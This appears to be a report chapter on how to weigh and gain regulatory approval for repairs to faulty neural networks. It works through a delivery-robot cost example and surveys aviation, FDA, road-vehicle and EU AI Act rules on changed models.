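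A system that is safe on average can still be dangerous in specific situations. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver in every specific situation. A reader of his next post, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, objected that a car that is worse in a few rare cases could be worth having if it greatly reduced deaths overall. This objection would be decisive if the company could only run the whole fleet or stop it, but it can also keep its cars away from school buses during loading times and still save lives everywhere else. The fleet's overall benefits are therefore a reason to keep it running, but not a reason to accept a risk the company could avoid.

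Insisting on a proof can leave more failures unfixed. A guaranteed repair might cover only 5% of real failures. An untested best-effort fix with an even chance of removing half of them would remove 25% on average, provided that it doesn't cause new ones. The developer needs tests mainly to check for new failures.

### Six questions about a fix

The right choice depends on facts about the particular failure:

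- How severe is the failure, and how severe could a new one be? If the worst outcome is an awkward reply, a few hundred test questions may be enough. If a patch could kill someone, 10,000 clean tests are weak evidence, because they are compatible with three deaths in 10,000 uses.
- Can anyone specify it? If the rule concerns distances or payment limits, the developer should have to explain why she isn't using a guaranteed repair or a guard. For misleading replies, there is no such repair to wait for.
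- How many real cases does the specification cover? The developer can compare it with past incident reports. If 12 of 30 reported failures fall within it, coverage is about 40%.
- Can the developer undo the change? She can often restore old software within a day, but not reverse an injury or recover a payment to a fraudster.
- How quickly would she notice a new failure? A blocked road is obvious, while people whom a lending model wrongly rejects may never find out. For aircraft parts whose failures stay hidden, UK CAA's *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition* calls for a conservative estimate of the failure probability.
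- Can she restrict the system in the meantime? If so, waiting for a better fix costs service instead of safety.

Regulators in other fields already weigh such factors when a product in use turns out to be defective. Under European aviation guidance, an aircraft may carry extra risk before its repair for only a small fraction of its life, according to *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the factors it weighs for medical devices in *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016). Under the draft of that guidance, the agency could use these factors to judge whether a company's proposed correction was adequate, according to FDAnews' *Guidance Outlines Risk Benefit Factors Used in FDA Enforcement Decisions* (2016).

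### Twelve weeks with a faulty delivery robot

Suppose a company's delivery robots stop in the middle of a crosswalk an average of 2.5 times a week. Without a fix, they would fail this way about 30 times in 12 weeks.

Engineers can fine-tune the robots' network within one week. They estimate a 70% chance that fine-tuning removes 80% of the failures and a 30% chance that it does nothing. Separately, they estimate a 20% chance that it introduces a new failure, such as rolling into a cyclist's path, that would happen 0.25 times a week. A guaranteed repair would take eight weeks. Its specification covers only crossings with traffic signals, where 40% of the failures happen. We assume, in the repair's favor, that it causes no new failures, although its proof doesn't rule them out elsewhere.

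For the best-effort fix, the expected numbers are:

- 2.5 old failures in the first week
- 11 × 2.5 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 12.1 old failures in the other 11 weeks
- 11 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55 new failures

With the best-effort fix, the total is about 15 failures. With the guaranteed fix, there are 8 × 2.5 = 20 failures before it arrives and 4 × 2.5 × 0.6 = 6 afterward, for a total of 26. If all failures are equally harmful, the best-effort fix is clearly better, and it would still be slightly better if its chance of working were only 25%.

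But a collision with a cyclist is much worse than a blocked crosswalk. If a new failure is *w* times as harmful as an old one, the two fixes are equally good when 14.6 + 0.55*w* = 26, so *w* is about 21. Anyone who thinks hitting a cyclist is more than 21 times as bad as blocking a crosswalk should prefer to wait for the guaranteed fix, if those are the only two options. This threshold depends on the 20% chance of a new failure, which is a guess. If the chance were 10%, the threshold would be about 41.

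Being able to undo the change matters a great deal. Suppose the company notices the first new failure at once and immediately goes back to the old software. The expected number of new failures falls from 0.55 to 0.19. The expected number of old failures rises from 14.6 to 16.6, because they return once the fix is withdrawn. With both changes, the threshold rises from 21 to about 50.

The company could also release both fixes in turn. If the guaranteed repair removes 40% of the failures that remain after fine-tuning, the total falls to about 13. The engineers would need a new proof for the combined network. If they can't get it, they have to choose between the fine-tuned network and the guaranteed one after week eight. From then on, the fine-tuned network is expected to cause 1.1 old and 0.05 new failures a week, and the guaranteed one 1.5 old failures. Switching to the guaranteed network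 is better only if a new failure is more than eight times as harmful as an old one. By then, the engineers have seven weeks of records and can rely less on their original guesses.

Finally, suppose the company can prevent 90% of the failures by keeping the robots on blocks where they rarely have to cross a street.

| Option | Old failures | New failures | Weeks restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 30 | 0 | 0 |
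| Best-effort fix after week 1 | 14.6 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Guaranteed fix after week 8 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-effort fix, guaranteed fix added after week 8 | 12.8 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Best-effort fix, guaranteed fix replaces it after week 8 | 16.2 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Restriction for 8 weeks, then guaranteed fix | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Restriction for 12 weeks, no fix | 3 | 0 | 12 |

Restricting the robots until the guaranteed fix is ready is safer than any option without a restriction, no matter how people weigh the new failures. It prevents about five blocked crosswalks and half a collision compared with releasing both fixes in turn, but the company loses deliveries for eight weeks. If blocked crosswalks were the only harm, a company might reasonably decide against the restriction. If the patch could injure a cyclist, the company should accept it.

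### What a regulator should ask for

The developer should state its claim about the fix in numbers. Koopman criticizes Waymo for reporting "material improvement" after a software update, a phrase that no later result could contradict. The robot company could instead claim that blocked crosswalks will fall from 2.5 a week to 0.5 or fewer while its robots cross streets as often as before. If the claim left out the number of crossings, the company could meet its target by making fewer deliveries. Slotkin likewise complains that American crash reports don't have to include the miles driven.

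The evidence should include the tests on new cases, the negative flips, the assumptions behind any estimate such as the 70%, and the results of the company's earlier fixes. If two fixes for the same fault have already failed, 70% is hard to defend for a third. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith told the US Senate that it is hard to determine an automated vehicle's safety in advance, but possible to assess the trustworthiness of the company behind it. One way to assess this without relying on the company's reputation is to compare its past claims with what happened afterward.

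The regulator should set a review date and a condition for withdrawal before release. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly calls for developers to state which observations would require them to restrict or revalidate the system. For the robots, a sensible first review is four weeks after release. By then, there should have been about two blocked crosswalks if the fix works and about ten if it is useless. If the regulator withdraws the fix when there have been five or more, and the failures are independent, a working fix has about a 5% chance of being withdrawn and a useless one has about a 3% chance of being kept.

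New failures take longer to rule out. If they occur at 0.25 a week, the chance of seeing none is 37% over the first four weeks and 5% over 12 weeks. The regulator should therefore schedule a second review after 12 weeks and require withdrawal at the first collision the new software causes.

The condition also has to specify what happens after a withdrawal. The old software still blocks crosswalks 2.5 times a week, so the company should have to restrict the robots until it has another fix.

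## Getting a changed model approved in aviation

Aviation authorities must approve the design of aircraft equipment before it flies, and any later changes to that design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are still working out how to grant a neural network its initial approval. A company that wants to repair an approved network has to piece together a procedure from the rules for ordinary software and non-binding guidance on machine learning.

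### How ordinary airborne software is approved

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, working out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or gave wrong information. The worst effect determines the software's level. Level A is for failures that could cause a fatal crash. Levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor effects, and Level E is for failures that don't affect safety. DO-178C, the software standard that both authorities accept, has 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D.

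At Level C and above, the company must link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. It must also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests run. Engineers must explain or remove any code that no test reaches, because it might do something nobody asked for. The standard relies on disciplined development rather than a measured failure rate, because nobody can test for the billions of hours needed to verify the strictest targets.

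The links also make repairs manageable. If an engineer corrects one line of code, the links show which requirements depend on it and which tests to run again.

### Why a trained network fits badly

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describes problems with applying this process to a neural network. Engineers can't interpret a single weight, so they can't link it to a requirement. Structural coverage also becomes useless, because one test can run all of the code.

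The small network from the earlier sections shows why. Its code multiplies, adds and then applies the ReLU, which has one branch for positive sums and one for the rest. In a test at input 0.5, the second hidden unit is on and the other two are off, so this one test runs both branches and every line. The output, −0.5, is within the required range of −0.8 to −0.4, so the test passes. Coverage is 100%, but the network still violates its specification at input 1.

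The missing links are a particular problem for repairs because a changed weight may affect any requirement, so the engineers have to rerun every test.

All this evidence applies to one fixed set of weights. A network that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one the authority had examined. EASA therefore doesn't accept systems that learn during operation. The FAA distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and will start with models that stay unchanged after deployment, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Under both policies, engineers have to make a repair on the ground and release it as a new version.

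### What EASA asks for

EASA's concept paper of March 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covers systems that assist people or act under their full oversight. Companies can use it to prepare applications until there are formal rules. For now, EASA accepts networks trained on labeled examples only in software at Level C or below. Collision-avoidance software for airliners is usually Level B, so even a perfect proof would not get a network approved for that use.

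EASA calls its approach learning assurance. In outline, the company has to:

1. Define the operating conditions the network must handle, such as ranges of weather and brightness.
2. Collect and label data that cover these conditions, with separate sets for training, for choosing between versions and for the final test.
3. Train the network and document how.
4. Test the trained network, including with noisy, unusual and deliberately misleading inputs.
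5. Convert it for the aircraft's computer and test it again there.

EASA also asks for a generalization bound, which is a limit on how much worse the network may perform in operation than it did in development. One classic formula gives

gap < √((*d*·ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ))/*n*),

where *n* is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and *d* measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. For *d* = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 5%, the limit is 23 percentage points. Bringing it down to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples.

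EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and points to bounds calculated from a large, separate test set. These bounds don't depend on the size of the network. By a standard formula, about 15,000 independent test cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate.

The bound from the classic formula holds for every possible setting of the weights at once, so it still applies after a repair that keeps the architecture, but it is rarely tight enough to be useful. A bound from a test set needs new test cases if the engineers used any of the old ones to find or fix the failure.

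EASA calls formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about software, a "promising" way to show robustness, but adds that they appear to be limited to "local evaluations", such as the neighborhood of one input. This assessment is fair for camera images but too pessimistic for small networks with a few numerical inputs, since researchers had already repaired a collision-avoidance network with a proof that covered its entire input space.

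EASA also expects engineers to need proofs or other special methods to show that the network keeps its properties when they convert it for the aircraft's computer. EASA doesn't require a proof that the network is safe, and it doesn't discuss guaranteed repair.

### What the FAA asks for

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's 2024 roadmap as a set of principles, such as starting with low-risk functions and keeping existing methods wherever they work. Their summary includes no requirement for a formal proof and no procedure for repairing a model. The FAA settles such questions with each applicant in a document called an issue paper.

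Collins Aerospace used this process for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a conventional program that needs much more computation. The software is Level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, data and training, and supplied test results on its accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper that explains how such evidence can satisfy the rules for several types of equipment.

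This is a worked example of certification, but it doesn't show how to certify a system with formal methods, because Bezzecchi and colleagues list no proof among the evidence. They also give no test figures, so their account doesn't show how accurate the network had to be. Cofer works for Collins, and an outsider might have been more critical.

The FAA also expects applicants to set requirements for certain properties of the finished model and to show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the expected error, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Guaranteed repair fits this approach well because it provides a proof about the finished network.

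### Is the repair a minor or a major change?

Suppose an approved network of this kind sometimes recommends an altitude that a heavily loaded aircraft can't reach in warm air. Engineers adjust the weights to correct this, and the company has to classify the change before releasing the new version.

Under European rule 21.A.91 and its close US counterpart, 21.93, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The classification mostly determines who approves the change. A European company with an approved design organization can usually approve minor changes itself, but normally sends major ones to EASA for approval.

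The United States has a separate test for changes to equipment approved independently of any aircraft. A change is major if the manufacturer would need a substantially complete new investigation to show that the equipment still meets its standard. The manufacturer can make minor changes without further approval, but has to send the FAA the revised data.

These rules don't mention neural networks, so applying them to networks takes inference. EASA's guidance for ordinary software treats a change to Level C code as major only if it is deep, such as reworking the program for a new processor. A small repair to a Level C or D network could therefore be minor. At Levels A and B, a code change is normally major unless engineers only moved a parameter within a range they had already verified. Weights are parameters, but nobody verifies a network for a whole range of weights, so this exception is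 unlikely to help once authorities accept networks at those levels.

The best evidence for the classification is probably a comparison of the old and new networks across all operating conditions. If their advice differs only for heavy aircraft in warm air, the company can make a strong case that the change is minor. But if fine-tuning has also changed the advice for light aircraft in cold air, the company can hardly claim that operational characteristics are unaffected. The first companies to make such a repair should ask the authority for its view before they rely on this argument.

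### What has to be done again

A minor change still needs evidence. EASA describes four kinds of change to a previously approved model and lists which evidence a company may reuse for each. The table simplifies that list.

| Evidence | New location, such as another airport | New function | New training software | New onboard computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Repeat for new ranges | Repeat | Reuse | Reuse |
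| Data collection and labeling | Repeat | Repeat | Reuse | Reuse |
| Training and testing the model | Mostly repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Reuse |
| Conversion and tests on the onboard computer | Mostly repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

After any of these changes, the company also has to confirm that its data were adequate and its checks complete.

The list doesn't include changing the weights to correct a failure. A note at the start of the passage says that "modifications to previously developed models is not warranted". This could mean either that the passage doesn't cover such modifications or that companies shouldn't make them. Either way, EASA doesn't list which evidence can be reused for a repair.

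The closest match to a repair is the change of training software, where the task and the data stay the same but the weights may change. By analogy, a company that repairs its network using only existing data could reuse the evidence about those data but would have to repeat the work on training, testing and conversion.

If the engineers fine-tune the network on new flight records, they also have to document where the records came from, whether the labels are correct and how well the records represent real flights. EASA's section on transfer learning requires engineers to repeat almost all of the steps when they retrain an existing model for a new or adapted task. A cautious company should plan to do the same after fine-tuning all of the network's weights.

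EASA warns that if testing on the final test set reveals a weakness and the engineers go back to improve the data or the training, the old test set may no longer be valid and they may need a new, independent one. A failure that pilots report doesn't compromise the test set in this way, but it shows that the set missed something, so the engineers should add cases with heavy aircraft and warm air before they test the repaired network.

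EASA expects training records that show how the error fell during training, and evidence that the training is reproducible. A repair that a solver computes from a linear program has no training curve. The company could offer the solver's input, settings and result instead, but the authority would have to agree.

The choice of repair method also affects the amount of work. The decoupled network has a second channel, so the company would have to write new code for it and take that code through DO-178C. A method that keeps the architecture changes only the stored weights, so the program that runs the network could stay the same. This is a good reason to prefer such a method even if it takes longer to find a solution.

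### What a proof could replace

Formal proof is established in airborne software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows companies to replace some tests with proofs if the method is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. Airbus was already using proofs in place of some tests of individual program units on the A380. But those proofs concern code that people wrote to detailed requirements, and a network's weights have no such requirements.

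A requirement on a network's inputs and outputs is the easiest kind to prove. In the cruise-level example, this could be "never recommend an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling for its current weight and the air temperature". If the network has four numerical inputs, the engineers can divide each input's range into ten parts, which gives 10,000 boxes with 16 corners each. They set each box's limit to the lowest ceiling that applies anywhere inside it. Tao and colleagues' repair of a collision-avoidance network used 27,600 pieces, so a problem of this size is realistic.

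If the repair succeeds, the proof covers every combination of inputs in the 10,000 boxes. It would be strong evidence for the robustness that EASA asks about and for the limits on output that the FAA wants to see. The company would still have to show by other means that:

- the table of ceilings is correct for this type of aircraft
- the weight and temperature that reach the network are accurate
- the recommendations still save fuel, since a network that always recommended a very low altitude would satisfy the proof
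- the network on the onboard computer behaves like the one in the proof, despite rounding
- pilots understand the advice and notice when it is wrong.

The third item needs ordinary tests on new flights, and the fifth needs trials with pilots. The proof therefore replaces only the part of the evidence that concerns the reported failure.

Under DO-178C, a tool that replaces a verification step must also be qualified unless someone checks its output. EASA (2026), in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, applies the same principle to AI-based tools. Such a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on that output in safety-related work without this verification.

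For a guaranteed repair, this should mean the company doesn't have to qualify the program that found the new weights, as long as it checks the finished network completely. It would still have to qualify the verifier, which is hard because researchers have found bugs in such programs. If the verifier writes out its proofs, the company could instead qualify the simpler program that checks them.

### The joint standard is late

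SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, are writing a common standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Companies hope the American and European aviation authorities will both accept it, as they accept DO-178C, so that one set of evidence satisfies both.

In August 2025, the working group aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It was still dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned a second ballot for March 2026. The group missed its June target, and its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. Documents on supporting information and use cases should follow in June 2027.

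The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labeled examples and stay fixed after training. Like EASA, the working group goes no higher than Level C for aircraft. But the August 2025 draft goes one level higher than EASA's guidance allows for air traffic control software, so a system could meet the standard and still be ineligible for approval in Europe.

The working group's presentation of that draft doesn't explain how to approve a repaired model. It does treat a deployed model like any other software. A correct model qualifies even with open problem reports, which are the usual way to document known faults that remain in approved software, but an incorrect model doesn't qualify. This suggests that a company could leave a harmless failure in place if it documents the failure and shows it is acceptable. For a network that occasionally recommends an unreachable altitude, a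 warning in the pilot's manual might be safer than a hurried repair that changes the advice elsewhere.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is concerned that the standard may not be ready in time to support European rules. The FAA objects that the standard concentrates on how companies develop a network and gives too little attention to the deployed result.

For repairs, the FAA has a good point, because after a failure the authority mainly needs to know whether this particular network now behaves correctly. A standard focused on the training process could also favor fine-tuning over a solver's repair, even if only the solver's repair came with a proof.

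### EASA's rules and the first approvals

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. It sets out detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, which would not be legally binding in themselves. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework to the regulations for individual areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

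EASA (2026) has proposed a third edition of the concept paper and opened it for comments until August 12. The new edition would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. In its September paper, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and includes change management in the evidence that authorities should consider, but it doesn't say how much evidence an update needs.

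The first European approvals also seem to be late. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected them by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, wrote that the first would probably go to systems that warn pilots when they may overrun the runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. EASA's September summary of its recent AI work mentions no approval of either kind.

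Companies that can't wait have to negotiate with the regulator. In Europe, EASA can use its concept paper to set special conditions for a project, and in the United States, the FAA can agree to an issue paper. A company that expects to repair its network should use these first negotiations to settle how it will classify later changes to the weights and which evidence it may reuse. This is much easier before a failure than while the equipment is grounded.

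## Getting a changed model approved in medicine, road vehicles and EU law

Aviation authorities classify a change after the company has designed it. US rules for medical devices and the EU's AI Act let companies have some changes assessed in advance. The company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and this description becomes part of the original assessment. If the company later makes one of these changes in the agreed way, it doesn't need a new approval. The rules for road vehicles are similar, but the authority's advance check mainly covers the carmaker's process for handling updates.

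This approach works well for routine improvements but less well for repairs, because a company can't list a failure that nobody has found yet.

### The three parts of an FDA plan

In the United States, a company must normally make a new submission to the FDA before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, provided the device remains safe and effective, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

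FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts, which FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device should reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria, the results a new version must achieve before release.
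- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The FDA wants a plan to cover a small number of specific changes, all within the device's intended use. It will consider plans for models that update themselves, but suggests that companies set firm limits on those updates. EASA doesn't accept self-updating models in aircraft.

The guidance is not binding, but if a company departs from an authorized plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can have it seized.

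### A repaired X-ray classifier

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes so that radiologists can read the most worrying images first. Its plan allows the company to retrain the model on new data to raise its sensitivity (the share of misplaced tubes it catches) and to extend the program to new X-ray machines.

Suppose the program catches 85% of misplaced tubes and the plan sets a target of 90%. Hospitals then report that it often misses tubes that look faint on X-rays taken at the bedside. If the program is already approved for these machines, the repair fits the plan, although nobody had this failure in mind when writing it. The company would then:

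1. Collect new bedside X-rays, have radiologists label them by the method in the protocol, and lock some away for testing. The FDA says the test images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images.
2. Retrain only the parts of the model that the protocol allows it to change.
3. Test the new version against the acceptance criteria, and compare it with both the original version and the latest one.
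4. Release the update, revise the labeling, tell users what has changed and monitor the results.

Comparing each update with the original version prevents a slow decline. If each update were instead compared with the previous version and allowed to lose two points of specificity (the share of correctly placed tubes that the program leaves unflagged), five updates could lose ten points in total without any of them failing its test.

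The wording of the acceptance criteria can decide whether a retrained model passes. Suppose the model catches 368 of the 400 misplaced tubes in the test set, which is 92%. If the criterion is a measured rate of at least 90%, the model passes. If the lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to be above 90%, the model fails, because the interval reaches down to about 89%. The same rate on 1,000 misplaced tubes would narrowly pass. With a plan, the company has to choose the criterion before it sees the result, which is probably the plan's greatest benefit for patients.

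If the model fails the test, the company must record the failure and may not release the change. It can repeat the test only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, so it can't keep testing until a version passes by luck.

The FDA asks companies whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model, and whether they will tell anyone if a result changes in a way that matters clinically. A company that reran the data would find the negative flips and the patients they affect, though the FDA doesn't require it to count the flips.

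### When an urgent fix falls outside the plan

A fix can fall outside the plan because the plan doesn't list that kind of change. For example, if the model needs a second X-ray, taken from the side, to find faint tubes, and the plan doesn't mention such images, the company has to assess the change under the ordinary rules. Under those rules, a minor change needs only internal records, but repairing a serious failure will usually affect safety significantly and so require a new submission.

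A planned change can also need a new submission if the company uses a method that isn't in the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different method from the one in the protocol to decide which answers are correct. That alone requires a new submission. By the same logic, if a protocol describes only retraining, a company can't use it for weights that a solver computed, even if the result is better. A company that might want to use guaranteed repair should therefore describe it in the plan from the start.

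Finally, the fix may miss its acceptance criteria. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August 2025 guidance, too, requires a new submission for a change that falls outside the plan or fails its criteria.

The guidance on plans offers no faster route for emergencies. While the company prepares a submission, it can tell hospitals not to rely on the program for bedside X-rays, or go back to an earlier version if that version didn't have the fault. The FDA asks whether the plan contains criteria for such a rollback. A company should always include them, because it may need them when it has no time to negotiate.

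### How companies use these plans

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. They call this a missed opportunity and say that what prevents wider use hasn't been identified. One possible reason is that many companies don't intend to change their models much. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after release, notes that models on the market are generally locked.

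The plans are also hard for outsiders to judge. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the devices with plans. For one device in ten, there was no list of changes, so a hospital that buys such a device can't tell which changes to expect.

Apple's Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature 2.0, which checks pulse data from a watch for signs of atrial fibrillation, is a better example. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, its public summary describes a list of modifications that define "the region of potential changes" to the algorithms, and a protocol for testing them.

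Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans, shows what happens when a company uses its plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe an update that adds a second network, which also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these are missing, the program uses the old model. Imvaria, the maker, helped write the paper. It dates the plan to the original authorization in 2024, while FDA (2025) lists "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" as a separate clearance of November 7, 2025. (PCCP is short for predetermined change control plan.)

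The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version recognized the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it, up from 34, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, up from 188. The versions disagreed on ten patients. Since the net gain was six correct answers, the update must have corrected eight wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. The paper doesn't report these two negative flips, although two in 300 is a good result.

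One acceptance criterion required the new version to be less than ten percentage points worse than the old one, after allowing for chance. This limit is loose, since by a rough calculation a version that missed four more of the 83 patients would still have met it. But the plan also required sensitivity to be significantly above 30%, and that version would have failed this test. Regulators should therefore require a fixed minimum as well as a comparison with the old version.

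Another weakness of the test is that the scans date from 2005 to 2018. When FDA authorized the first version, its *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* warned that the results might not apply to newer equipment. Testing the update on the same scans took few resources and made the comparison precise, but it couldn't address that concern. The update was also an upgrade that left a known weakness in place, since both versions recognized the disease in only 11.8% of the affected patients whose lung capacity was still good.

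### Road vehicles

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator deals with defects mostly through recalls. The EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the carmaker can sell it. These countries share a set of UN regulations and recognize each other's approvals under them.

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, requires carmakers to have a software update management system, a documented process for planning, checking and recording updates. An authority inspects this process and certifies it for up to three years. Before each update, the carmaker has to determine whether the update affects any approved system, adds or changes functions, or affects anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely. If the update affects an approved system, the carmaker has to take it to the authority, which can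 accept that the approval still holds or ask for more evidence. Otherwise, the carmaker records its reasoning and releases the update.

Suppose a carmaker fine-tunes a network that recognizes lane markings. The carmaker can probably release the new version on its own if the network only draws lines on the parking display, but it has to involve the approval authority if the network also guides an approved lane-keeping system.

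Regulation 156 doesn't say how to answer these questions for a trained model. Fine-tuning can change any of a network's outputs, so a cautious carmaker should treat every function that uses the network as affected.

The regulation also requires a vehicle to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. This protects drivers from a failed installation, but not from an update that installs correctly and contains a worse model.

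ISO/PAS 8800 is a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles, published in December 2024. It treats development as a cycle that continues after release. When monitoring reveals a problem, engineers return to the safety requirements, data and tests, and revise the argument that the system is safe. The manufacturer largely decides how much of this work a particular change requires, so an authority has less to enforce than it does under an FDA plan.

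The newest rules are for self-driving vehicles. On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies it as Regulation No. 185 and lists cars, buses and trucks among the vehicles it covers. It was not yet in force in early December because countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them.

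The forum also adopted a parallel text for countries that don't use type approval, including the United States, but those countries still have to write it into their own law. The manufacturer has to present a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, stresses that the draft sets no single performance threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the other main requirements: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitoring and reporting after release.

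A safety case is a more flexible but less predictable way to approve a repair than a list of permitted changes. If a carmaker patches the part that predicts what pedestrians will do, it has to work out which evidence in the safety case the patch undermines. An honest company could find that most of its road tests no longer count, while a less careful one could argue that the patch is small and reuse nearly all the old evidence. The authority can't simply check the result against a number agreed in advance, so it needs enough expertise to judge which evidence still applies.

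### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the EU market. The company does this assessment itself for most stand-alone systems, such as a credit-scoring model, but usually has to involve an outside body for a diagnostic program.

The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance with the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts.

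A repair that keeps the same purpose can therefore avoid a new assessment if the company planned for it or if it doesn't affect compliance. Both conditions leave some uncertainty. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of planned changes has to be. "We may retrain the model" is surely too vague, but it's unclear whether a general description such as "retraining on new data from the same machines, with sensitivity of at least 90%" would be enough.

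The Act is also unclear on whether a change that only improves accuracy "affects" compliance. If it does, a company would need a new assessment to correct the kind of failure the Act is meant to prevent. A better criterion would be whether the change could make the system less compliant, which a developer could check by testing for drawdown and negative flips.

Article 43(4) explicitly exempts changes that the company determined in advance, but it refers to systems that "continue to learn" after release. A company with a fixed model has to rely on the definition in Article 3(23) instead, which should lead to the same result.

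Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider. A bank that buys a high-risk credit model and substantially modifies it, for example, takes on the provider's obligations. Fine-tuning the model to fix a failure could count as a substantial modification, so the bank should first ask the supplier to make the repair or include it among the planned changes.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

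- December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, including medical devices.

Systems already on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which the Act's preamble equates with a substantial modification. This discourages major repairs. If a lender finds a serious fault in an old credit model in 2028, a major repair might require it to bring the whole system into compliance, while leaving the fault alone would not. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may still force the lender to act. Companies with old systems have reason to look for faults now, while they can repair them without triggering the new rules.

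In the EU, medical devices fall under device law as well as the AI Act, and device law has its own test for significant changes. A planned update could therefore be exempt under the AI Act and still need a review under device law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to device law, according to Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. They welcome the idea but point out that such plans cover only changes a company can anticipate, and that in the American experience much depends on what the regulator will accept. One of them works for Philips, which makes medical devices. Separately, the Commission has until August 2, 2027, to decide where device law already protects patients well enough to limit the AI Act's requirements.

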